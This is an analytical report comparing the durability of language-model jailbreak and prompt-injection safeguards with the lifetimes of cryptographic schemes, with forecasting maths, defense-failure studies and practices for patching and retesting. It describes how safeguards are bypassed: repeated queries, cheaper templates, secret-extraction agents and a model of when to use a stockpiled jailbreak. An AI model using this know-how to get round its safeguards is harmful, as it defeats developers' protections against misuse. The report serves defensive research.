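Four early Llama models, Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2, were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. Llama 2 7B scored 0.21 on the exam. By its fitted curve, an attacker with the same score would succeed less than 2 percent of the time, and one would need a score of about 0.90 to succeed on half the requests. These figures are rough because the curve fits this model badly. Later Llama models did not have this advantage, and for Llama 3.1 70B the predicted success rate of an equally capable attacker is 82 percent. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that heavy safety training can keep a model secure against much stronger attackers.

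The curve can be consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that capability explained just under 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The institute compared different targets, whereas each fitted curve follows one target as the attacker changes. Differences in safety training between targets show up in b, which ranges from −4.15 for Llama 2 7B to 2.98 for Qwen 2.5 32B. With a typical slope of 1.5, a developer would have to raise a model's exam score from 0.21 to 0.97 to get the same protection as from that difference in b. Variation this large could easily hide the effect of capability in a comparison of models from several companies. Panfilov and colleagues also left out the four early Llama models when they fitted a single curve across targets.

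The attackers differed too, since the institute's data came from human contestants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on their contest, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), by a team that included researchers from Gray Swan and Meta, again found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness in a later contest. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the more capable models. If human attackers were still ahead of all the targets, differences in the targets' capabilities may not yet have mattered much. The differences in safety training are the better-supported explanation, since the institute also attributes robustness mostly to developers' efforts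 to improve it.

A developer can therefore use the curve to forecast how a model will fare against more capable attackers, but only after fitting the curve to that model. The fits are weakest for some of the closed models that matter most. The curve explains 29 percent of the variation in success rates for OpenAI's o3 and 31 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 80 percent for several Qwen models. The developer should also fit the curve to the requests of most concern, because success rates were substantially higher on a second set of requests that focused on catastrophic misuse.

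Better attack methods also shift the whole curve, so an attacker of the same capability succeeds more often. A forecast based only on exam scores leaves this out. AI agents have begun to improve attack algorithms, as they did with factoring software, so more capable models may develop better methods as well as being better attackers.

### More attempts and more computing

An attacker can also make up for a weak method by trying more often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the agent contest's follow-up tests, a single query made models break the rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, and ten queries raised the figure to nearly 100 percent for most models.

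Developers can forecast some of this increase from failed attempts. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it usually refuses may still have a small chance of working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated that chance for each of up to 1,000 requests, then used the ten highest estimates to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set of requests.

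The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest success probability among the requests shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 requests works once in 10^6 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, the best of 10,000 requests will work about once in 460 tries and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no successes.

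When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for chemical and biological misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. A factor of ten is 3.3 bits, so a defender would need a margin of about that size just to cover typical forecasting errors.

The larger set always came from the same source as the smaller one, and nobody adapted the requests to the model. In the example of the developer who tested ten methods in January, this technique could help predict the results of 100,000 more prompts from those methods, but not the results of the eleventh method in June.

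*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured attackers' effort in computing operations instead of attempts. The table gives the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to reach a 50 percent success rate against two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's internal gradients | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20× (4.3 bits) |
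| Rewriting by a second language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5× (1.3 bits) |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8× (1.5 bits) |

An attacker who wants to save computation will use the templates on either model, so the larger model adds a margin of 1.5 bits, not 4.3. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the target's size, because the attack runs the target many times per step and the larger one is about 15 times bigger. An attacker using a commercial service would pay the developer's price instead of supplying that computation.

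Robustness can also fall when a model's size stays the same. For Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, the computation needed for the template attack fell by half, or one bit, between the first and last stages of post-training. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small open models with at most ten queries per request, and none of their attacks adapted to a defense, so their figures are more useful for comparing attacks than for setting a margin on a commercial system.

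### Defenses that failed after long quiet periods

All these forecasts need a measurable signal to extrapolate from. The April 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, in which an AI agent tried to extract three secrets from a model's instructions, often produced very little signal. The agent made ten attempts per round, and the study scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret revealed and smaller amounts for other fragments of the instructions.

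Five defenses had scores near zero until they failed, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. Each time, the highest score jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. The defense that lasted longest placed security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. Its worst score was 0.05 in a 25-round test but 0.95 in the longer test.

The scoring exaggerates the jumps somewhat, because an answer that reveals all three secrets adds 0.90 at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with no added defense, failed in steps over 300 rounds rather than all at once. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and so benefits from the conclusion that short tests are misleading.

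Even so, a defender who drew a trend line through the early scores would have forecast almost no risk. A constant one in 250 chance of a break per round would also tend to produce a long quiet period and then a break, so the sudden failures don't necessarily mean that the defenses were getting weaker.

Suppose the chance of a break is the same in every round, and the defender initially considers all values of that chance equally likely. After 25 rounds without a break, the defense has about a 51 percent chance of lasting another 25, but a 10 percent chance of lasting through round 250. One of the five defenses did last that long. A defense must survive about 250 rounds before it has even odds of surviving another 250. The odds are worse if the attacker learns from each round.

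Partial failures can give earlier warning. Fragments of the instructions usually leaked before any secrets did, so a defender who recorded them would have known that the defense was imperfect, though not when it would fail. One defense combined every method except an output filter. Over 500 rounds, 23 of the 5,000 attacks against it produced a leak, but the worst score was 0.10, too low to include a secret. By the same calculation, it would have had about even odds of keeping its secrets for another 500 rounds.

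## How the cryptographic and jailbreak records compare

Researchers published weaknesses in MD5, SHA-1 and RSA years before anyone broke them in practice. Such early warning has been rare for language model safeguards. The table shows the time between the first published weakness and the practical break, with language models in the last four rows.

| Defense | Designed or released | First published weakness | Practical break | Interval | Warning | Response |
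|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | 1993 | August 2004 | 11 years | Attacks on its inner routine | Certification authorities dropped it in December 2008 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | Early 2017 | 12 years | Falling cost estimates | Browsers set a January 2017 deadline |
| RSA, 512-bit keys | 1977 | 1978 | August 1999 | 21 years | A formula for the cost of factoring | Longer keys |
| AES-128 | 1998 | 2011 | None by December 2026 | At least 15 years | A loss of under two bits | None needed |
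| Rainbow | 2005 | By 2008; below NIST's requirements in 2020 | Early 2022 | 2 years from the 2020 attacks | The 2020 attacks | Designers defended the parameters in 2020 |
| SIKE | 2011 | July 2022 | July 2022 | None | Attacks on variants it did not use | Web tests had already paired it with X25519 |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | February 3, 2025 | Sixth day | Sixth day | None | Partial successes in the earlier bounty | Prizes, then changes to later versions |
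| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 | None | None | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | By June 12, scope disputed | 3 days or less | Testers' progress toward a universal jailbreak | Withdrawal, new classifier, return on July 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 24, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | None | None | None reported |

The intervals differ partly because of how people find attacks. A cryptanalyst can count the steps of an attack that no computer could finish. This is how Wang's team published a weakness in SHA-1 twelve years before anyone produced a collision. People find jailbreaks by running them against a model, so a jailbreak that works is practical as soon as someone finds it. For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent of a theoretical break is a partial success, such as the nine reports in Anthropic's first bounty that succeeded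 on more than six of the ten questions.

The table can't show how often defenses fail. AES is the only defense in it that hasn't been broken, and each language model defense was included because someone reported a bypass.

### How long 22 cryptographic schemes lasted

Gupta and Rana tracked 22 schemes and families of schemes from their introduction up to 2025. Ten broke, at ages from 6 to 22 years, and 12 were still unbroken. They analyzed both groups together using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data. Each time a scheme breaks, the estimator multiplies the surviving share by the fraction of schemes still under observation at that age that did not break. An unbroken scheme counts up to its age in 2025 and then drops out.

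An estimated 52 percent of schemes survive to age 17. Only seven schemes have a record longer than 20 years. One of them, SHA-1, broke at 22, which lowers the estimated share by a seventh, to 45 percent. The estimated median survival time is therefore about 22 years, but the 95 percent interval for the share surviving past that age is wide, from 26 to 77 percent.

The 22-year figure depends on which attack counts as breaking SHA-1. Gupta and Rana use the first collision, in 2017. If they used Wang's theoretical attack in 2005, SHA-1 would be ten years old at its break, and the surviving share would fall below half at 17 years.

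Gupta and Rana's ages at break for MD5, SHA-1, Rainbow and SIDH (the scheme behind SIKE) agree with the papers that broke them, but their age for NTRUSign does not. They list NTRUSign, a lattice signature scheme from 2003, as broken at age 13, which would mean 2016. Nguyen (2006), in *A Note on the Security of NTRUSign*, recovered the secret key of the basic version from only 400 signatures and called that version totally insecure. The 2012 paper that Gupta and Rana cite for the break defeated versions with added countermeasures. The age should therefore be three or nine, depending on which version is counted. Either correction leaves the halfway point at 22 years.

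Age at break also differs from the interval in the table above. Rainbow was 17 years old when Beullens recovered a key, but only two years had passed since the attacks that put it below NIST's requirements. SIKE's underlying scheme was 11 years old when it was broken, and its users had no interval. A defender who has just read about a first weakness needs to know how long the scheme will last from that point, which a survival curve starting at the scheme's introduction can't provide.

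The share of schemes broken also depends on which schemes are counted. On Gupta and Rana's curve, 9 percent are broken within six years. Bernstein found that researchers had broken 48 percent of the submissions to NIST's post-quantum competition in about the same time. Gupta and Rana's 22 schemes include many that became famous or widely used, whereas the competition took in designs that few people had yet examined. A new safeguard is more like the competition entries. The ten breaks in Gupta and Rana's data are also not independent, since Wang's team announced collisions for MD4 and MD5 together. Gupta and Rana accept that ten events are too few for firm statistics.

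### Fast drift followed by nine quiet years

Gupta and Rana treat drift and jumps as separate risks and attribute the failures in their dataset to jumps. This explanation fits SIKE well, but SHA-1 fell to a jump, Wang's attack, followed by 12 years of drift that made a collision practical.

Their example of drift is lattice sieving, the core of the best known attack on ML-KEM. Sieving searches for short vectors in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Its running time is roughly 2^(c × β), where β is the size of the blocks that the attack works on and c is an exponent that better algorithms reduce. For ML-KEM-768, β is about 637. Between 2008 and 2016, researchers lowered c from 0.415 to 0.292:

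*(0.415 − 0.292) × 637 = 78.35 bits*

The exponent fell by an average of 9.79 bits per year over eight years, then did not change over the next nine. A defender who extrapolated the earlier trend from 2016 to 2025 would have wrongly deducted another 88 bits from the remaining 186 and rated the scheme at 98 bits.

Gupta and Rana advise against extrapolating the rate. They model improvements as random arrivals and use the years without an improvement to lower the expected frequency. Their model gives a 64 percent chance of at least one improvement within five years and an expected loss of 16.8 bits from the first one, after allowing for the chance that none arrives. Other starting assumptions give an expected loss between 9.4 and 19.8 bits. They count four past improvements when setting the frequency but divide the 78 bits by three to get the average size. Using four for both would lower the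 expected loss to about 13 bits.

Lattice research became busy again in 2026, but the new results concerned proofs. *Smooth Sailing through Spherical Shells* (2026) proved a running time with the exponent 0.292 for random lattices, and *Gaussian Difference Dynamics* (2026) broke a long-standing barrier in the proved bounds. The 186-bit estimate already assumed the 0.292 exponent, so the proof makes the estimate more trustworthy but doesn't lower it.

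### How much attack success each field can tolerate

An unexpected loss of several bits does little harm to a scheme that has 186. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini compared how much attack success researchers in three fields accept before they call a defense broken. He credited the comparison to a keynote on machine learning and security (Evans, 2018).

| Field | Success rate that defenders accept | Rate at which they call it broken | Increase |
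|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^−128 | 2^−127 | 2 times |
| Computer systems | 2^−32 | 2^−20 | 4,096 times |
| Machine learning | 2^−1 (half the time) | 2^0 (every time) | 2 times |

Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers both call a defense broken after it loses one bit of security. The machine-learning defense then has none left, but a 128-bit cipher still has 127 bits, enough to keep attackers out while its users replace it.

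Carlini's figure describes image defenses, and the best language model safeguards now do better per attempt. Gray Swan reports a 1.4 percent success rate for chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 2^−6, and the lowest rate in its November 2026 contest was 0.3 percent, or about 2^−8. Six to eight bits is still a small margin. Between 2017 and 2020, better techniques reduced the work of finding a SHA-1 collision by 3.5 bits, a factor of about 11. An improvement of that size would raise a 1.4 percent success rate to about 16 percent and cut the cost of a $14,200 jailbreak to about $1,250.

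Because the safety margin is so small, ordinary improvement in attacks soon lets them succeed. Other layers of defense, such as account bans, don't restore much of that margin. If each attempt succeeds independently 1.4 percent of the time and the developer bans an account after ten attempts, an attacker with one account has a 13 percent chance of success. After the same 3.5-bit improvement, the chance would be 82 percent, so the developer would need to notice the improvement and respond quickly.

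### What counts as a break

Anyone can check a SHA-1 collision in seconds by hashing the two files. But Anthropic and the US government could not agree on how much Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 had unlocked, and testers still use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal.

Carlini thinks machine learning is further behind than people assume because it lacks a good definition. In an earlier talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, he asked whether the field was where cryptography had been in the 1990s. He answered that it might be closer to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave secrecy a mathematical theory in the 1940s. To illustrate the problem with definitions, he cited the standard numerical measure of how much an attacker has altered a picture.

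Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, show what a precise definition would require. They consider a model that can produce any finite text, and a filter that must block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. Such a filter exists if and only if an algorithm can always determine whether a text is forbidden. This is possible for a list of banned phrases, but generally not for a rule about what a program will do when someone runs it. When no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

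The theorem concerns the number of texts the filter misjudges and sets no minimum on its average error, so the mistakes might all involve texts that nobody would ever request. Amer and colleagues point out that exact enforcement is still possible for outputs of limited length and for actions that a monitor can observe and stop. They recommend that a rule about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use of the system and the adversary it should withstand. These details would define what counts as breaking a safeguard, though people could still disagree about individual answers.

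Cryptographers also disagree about measurement. Gupta and Rana show that ML-KEM-768 is anywhere from six bits weaker to 126 bits stronger than AES-192, depending on how one weights an attacker's memory and whether the attacker has a quantum computer. Weighting memory at only 4.5 percent as much as time reverses the ranking based on time alone. The disagreement matters little in practice, because even the lowest estimate puts an attack far out of reach. FAR.AI's 40-fold range for one model and domain matters more, because the whole range lies below $1,000.

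### Hardness assumptions and the proofs about filters

RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring, a problem that mathematicians study for its own sake. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but everyone who attempts it adds to the evidence about RSA. Language model safeguards don't depend on any comparable problem, and evidence about one company's classifier is of little use in judging another's.

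Recent proofs show that some filters must fail. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no much faster filter screening incoming requests can distinguish certain harmful ones from harmless ones. An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, appeared in July 2025. The proof depends on the difference in computing time, since the model can run a computation that the filter doesn't have time for. The result therefore requires the filter to use substantially less computation than the model it guards, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) state.

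Commercial filters usually use much less computation than the models they protect, so the condition is realistic. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* still overstates the theorem. Ball and colleagues construct a model that an outside filter can't protect, but they do not show that any particular commercial model is like it. They consider this enough because a regulator without access to a model's internal workings would need a filter that works for every model. A developer has that access, and the theorem covers only filters that see nothing but text, so it does not apply to defenses such as the probe in Anthropic's production system.

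Their second theorem concerns filters on the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But it applies where harm is very hard to recognize, as with a business plan whose damage appears only years later. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize from the answer. Weapons instructions probably fall between these extremes, since an expert can judge them but automated graders still make errors.

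A third proof, by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that no finite set of guardrails resists every adversarial prompt. According to NIST's June 2026 announcement, the proof does not show attackers how to find such prompts.

These results separate language models from ciphers less sharply than they may seem to. AES also has an attack that always succeeds, which is to try every key. AES is secure because that search takes about 2^128 steps, but the proofs do not establish how long the search for a jailbreak takes on a commercial system. Vassilev's own goal is to make finding new exploits require more resources than attackers have. Cryptographers have the same goal, but they have a much better estimate of the resources an attack requires.

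### What a repair achieves

Developers can change a safeguard far faster than an industry can replace a hash function. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks, while certification authorities kept using MD5 for four years after the first collisions. Developers do not always act quickly, though. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites one simple, publicly known way around developers' instructions that worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

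The best data on repairs come from Tensor Trust, a game in which players wrote instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account and tried to break into one another's accounts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 563,349 attack records from the game in *What Victims Take Away*. Each player could read every attack on their own account. Owners returned within a week of the breach in only 27 percent of cases, but when they did, 32 percent had changed their defense within an hour of the breach and 78 percent within a week.

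The table shows how often attacks from the family that caused the breach succeeded afterwards. A family is a group of closely similar texts.

| Target | Before the defender's change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The breached defender | 52% | 22% |
| Other defenders in the same periods | 25% | 26% |

The success rate against other defenders barely changed, so the attacks had not stopped working in general. But the 52 and 22 percent figures come from partly different sets of breaches. In the 203 cases that allowed a direct comparison, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the breached defender than against others, with a 95 percent interval of about 13 to 36 points.

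A fall from 52 to 22 percent is a gain of 1.2 bits. It brought the breached defenders roughly level with everyone else, with almost no extra margin. Even the exact text that had caused the breach succeeded 36 percent of the time, down from 86 percent. Professional developers can do better against a known technique, as Anthropic did when it blocked Amazon's technique 99 percent of the time. These results also come from a game played in 2023 and 2024, mostly on GPT-3.5, in which players could change only their instructions, their access code and their choice of model.

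Cryptographers have also seen repairs fail. NTRUSign's proposers had a version that slightly disturbed each signature to hide the pattern that Nguyen's attack used. Ducas and Nguyen showed in *Learning a Zonotope and More* that the same basic attack worked on this version with 8,000 signatures. The countermeasure multiplied the number of signatures needed by 20, or a little over four bits, but left the underlying weakness in place.

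### Secret attacks, incentives and moving targets

Publishing a break has different effects in the two fields. Few people could have afforded to repeat the first SHA-1 collision, so the announcement mainly helped defenders. A published jailbreak is a working copy of the attack. In Tensor Trust, when an attack beat a player, that player used it against somebody else within a week 10 percent of the time. The rate was 0.03 percent for similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached the player. In 23 percent of the successful hijacks that Chen and colleagues traced, the attacker had received the text from another player before first using it. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking, which suggests that publication helps active attackers more than it creates new ones.

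Attackers may also keep their best methods secret, as the makers of the Flame malware did with their attack on MD5. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a reason why this could be more common for language models. Using a jailbreak risks exposing it, while waiting for a more capable model makes it more valuable. If the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, and its value rises by one unit with each doubling of model capability, which takes *τ* months, then the expected value of waiting *t* months is

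*2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)*

The best waiting time is *h* / ln 2 − *τ*, or zero if that is negative. The essay sets *τ* to 4.3 months. A jailbreak with a half-life of three months is best used almost at once, one with a half-life of six months after about four months, and one with a half-life of a year after 13 months. The result depends on the assumed growth in value, and the essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. If attackers are doing so, published results overstate the strength of current safeguards, and several withheld attacks could appear soon after a much more capable model does.

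Frequent model releases make a stockpile of jailbreaks less useful. For example, fewer of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.8 than on Opus 4.7. A secret jailbreak may keep working longer because the developer has not seen it. SHA-1, by contrast, stayed the same for 22 years, and each team of attackers could build on the previous team's results.

The same releases deprive defenders of a fixed target for measuring attack progress. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 12 weeks after Fable 5.

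### The analogy at its best and at its weakest

The analogy works best for young cryptographic schemes. Rainbow, SIKE and NTRUSign had little provable security, and their designers relied on the failure of earlier attacks. Developers of safeguards do the same. In both fields, a period without new attacks is weak evidence of security unless capable people were looking for them, and a fix for one attack may not stop a close variant. These lessons come from how people search for weaknesses, so they apply even if a safeguard doesn't resemble a cipher mathematically.

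Schneier writes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that adding one bit to a key takes the defender very little extra work and doubles the attacker's. He says computer security in general lacks this advantage, and describes it as a fast arms race in which the balance can shift overnight. Language model safeguards lack it too, since even PIGuard's small gain in robustness nearly halved the ordinary tasks its agent completed. This is the main obstacle to taking the analogy with cryptography further, because a developer who forecasts a loss of ten bits cannot make up for it by changing a setting, as an RSA user can by choosing a longer key.

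Williams-King and colleagues prefer a comparison with software security, likening prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker gets a program to treat data as commands. Programmers spent decades adding protections to languages that allow memory corruption, with little success, and the lasting remedy was to use languages that prevent it. By this analogy, developers should put less effort into strengthening filters and more into designs in which untrusted text can't act as a command. That advice fits agents that read email better than it fits jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user the model is supposed to obey. Software flaws are also easier to fix one at a time, whereas in Tensor Trust the same text that breached a defense often worked again after the repair.

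The objections are strongest against applying cryptography's numbers to language models. The rate of 9.79 bits a year did not hold even for lattice sieving, and the 22-year survival figure describes schemes that stayed fixed while experts studied them. The four language model defenses in the opening table lasted between about three days and three months.

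## Published ways to set the discount, with a worked example

There are too few recorded lifetimes of language model defenses to estimate a discount rate, but developers still have to decide how far to trust a current test result. Most published advice is about reducing the discount rather than estimating it. Developers can test harder, retest sooner, patch faster or add layers of defense, so that they rely less on a forecast.

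### Adding strength for expected drift

The Lenstra–Verheul rule for RSA keys adds enough strength to cover the drift expected by a chosen year. For a safeguard whose strength is a cost in dollars, a similar rule would be

*cost needed today = cost needed at the end of the horizon × g^t*

where *g* is the factor by which attacks get cheaper each year and *t* is the horizon in years. The rule assumes a steady, known rate. Nobody has published such a rate for jailbreaks, so the example below borrows one from the falling price of AI.

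FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for the strongest models it tested would cost at least $14,200. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The full study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If the cost of attacks fell at that rate, the $14,200 minimum would shrink to about $1,090 after a year. For the minimum to still be $14,200 after a year, it would have to be about $185,000 today, which is a margin of 3.7 bits (log₂ 13).

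The table repeats the calculation for slower rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. The last row uses Lenstra and Verheul's assumption that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months.

| Annual fall in attack cost | Source of the rate | $14,200 after three months | $14,200 after one year | Needed today for three months | Needed today for one year |
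|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye | $7,480 | $1,090 | $27,000 | $185,000 |
| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, upper end | $7,990 | $1,420 | $25,300 | $142,000 |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, lower end | $9,500 | $2,840 | $21,200 | $71,000 |
| 1.6-fold | Lenstra and Verheul, computing only | $12,700 | $8,950 | $15,900 | $22,500 |

The strength needed today varies eightfold with the choice of rate over a one-year horizon, but only by a factor of 1.7 over three months. A developer who doesn't know the rate can therefore gain more by shortening the horizon than by trying to estimate the rate better.

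Even the 13-fold rate may be too low for a new frontier model. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given performance level falls by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, the $14,200 would fall to about $4,800 in three months, and the developer would need $41,800 today.

### What the example leaves out

These figures are only an illustration. They reflect cheaper AI computing, on the assumption that computing makes up most of an attack's cost, and leave out new attack ideas, the attacker's skill and the developer's patches.

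The two estimates also use different prices. FAR.AI counted what the model's developer charges for each attempt, while Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman's study, tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score. If a rival releases a cheaper model, someone attacking Claude Fable 5 still pays Anthropic's price, and would benefit from the 13-fold fall only if Anthropic cut its prices equally fast. The 13-fold rate is more relevant to adaptive attacks in which a second model writes the attempts, but FAR.AI excluded those.

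An attacker's skill can matter as much as a year of falling prices. On the two weaker models, FAR.AI's expert succeeded 12 to 26 times as often as random search, while prices fall 13-fold a year. A new attack method could add to that gain. Allowing three bits (a factor of eight) for such jumps, as in this report's opening example, would raise the $185,000 to about $1.5 million.

A jump can also make the starting figure irrelevant. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum applied only to its own search method.

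### Testing harder now

FAR.AI's minimum rises with the number of failed attack variants, so about 19,500 failures instead of 1,500 would raise it to $185,000. The extra testing would either show that more of the margin already existed or reveal a cheap jailbreak, which the developer would want to know about before applying any discount.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards applies this approach to attacks that are already in circulation. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and rules for combining them. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defenses that other companies already run, so a model that fails it has weaknesses its developer could have fixed.

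Passing is much weaker evidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks improve, so a pass from July 2026 will be weaker evidence once a stricter version exists.

Clymer and colleagues suggest several precautions against weak tests. The developer hires red-teamers with proven skill, pays them well for successes and makes sure they have no stake in the company that would give them a reason to fail. The red-teamers get at least the resources of the attackers they stand in for, including information about the safeguards and months to search. They may also look for jailbreaks online or buy them on black markets. The developer trains on their attempts only through its normal patching, so that the safeguards don't become good at stopping only these testers.

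Such a test removes most of the discount needed for weak evaluation, which accounted for much of the fall in published defenses' results. A discount is still needed for attack methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Expiry dates and scheduled retests

A developer can also treat a test result as valid only for a fixed period, as in Clymer and colleagues' one-month forecast. At the 13-fold rate, one month of drift is only 0.3 bits, so a test result of $17,600 today would be enough to still have $14,200 at the end of the month.

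The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds retesting into its guidance for developers, which has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with help from outside testers.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify confidence that the safeguards will continue to meet the requirements.

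The last step requires a forecast, and the fourth limits how far ahead that forecast must extend. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, for example through a bug bounty, because it is hard to extrapolate safely between scheduled tests. Outside events can also make a result obsolete before its expiry date. AISI's account of how it evaluates models lists the discovery of new ways around safeguards and new software for running agents as significant developments.

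A short horizon helps against jumps only if the developer can respond before anyone does serious harm. Clymer and colleagues tested this with a simulation in which novices start dangerous projects at different times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk passed the acceptable limit three months after the jailbreak, so a developer that responded within one month would have acted in time. They also recommend practicing the response before release.

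That result depends on how long the harmful project takes. The simulated attackers needed months, but a month's delay would be far too long for attacks that could take days. Clymer and colleagues leave these faster threats as an open problem.

### Patching quickly

During red-teaming, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper updates its safeguards once a day and also after every three successful requests. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so three successful requests in the test represent a day of real use. An attacker who could use a hundred answers a day would get much more from each jailbreak than the test suggests.

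Fast patching also depends on fast detection. Suppose jailbreaks appear at random, once a month on average, and the developer fixes each one within a day. There will be a working jailbreak about 3 percent of the time. If the developer takes a week to learn of each jailbreak and then a day to fix it, the share rises to 23 percent. A jailbreak that its owner uses rarely and never publishes may last much longer.

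The calculation assumes that every repair works. Many repairs in the Tensor Trust game failed, so a developer should test a repair before counting the jailbreak as fixed.

### Layers that fail independently

Multiplying the failure rates of several layers gives a very large theoretical margin. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the US policy group ARI, gives the example of five layers that each block 90 percent of attacks. If the layers fail independently, only 0.001 percent of attacks get through all five, which is almost 17 bits of protection, or 3.3 bits per layer.

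The result depends heavily on the assumption that the layers fail independently. If 1 percent of attacks exploit a weakness that all five layers share, at least 1 percent get through, a thousand times as many as with independent layers. The margin falls to less than seven bits, and a sixth layer with the same weakness would add almost nothing.

Real systems perform much worse than the ideal calculation. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers are combining safeguards in this way, but skilled attackers could still get past them about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.001 percent in the ideal calculation. The comparison is loose because not all of the tests behind the report's figure covered systems with five layers.

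Timm and colleagues recommend layers that examine different things: the text going in and out, the model's hidden reasoning and its internal activity. To measure how often such layers still share a weakness, a developer has to let testers attack all of them at once and record how often an attack that beats one also beats the others. The developer should base the margin on that joint failure rate instead of multiplying the layers' separate failure rates.

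### Safety cases and the evidence that would overturn them

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep attackers from using the capability. According to ARI, Anthropic made a similar switch under its own framework in May 2025, when it activated stricter protections because Claude Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons.

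An inability case needs a discount too, because people learn to get more out of an existing model. The UK AI Security Institute improved the software that let one model use tools, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best version had to process about 13 percent as much text as a basic one to reach the same success rate, a reduction of almost three bits with no change in the model or in computing prices.

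For a model that does need safeguards, Clymer and colleagues convert red-team results into risk with what they call an uplift model:

*p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)*

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker gets answered, *Q* is how many the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Each *p* is the chance that the project succeeds after a given time. In the equation, safeguards delay an attacker, who may give up before finishing.

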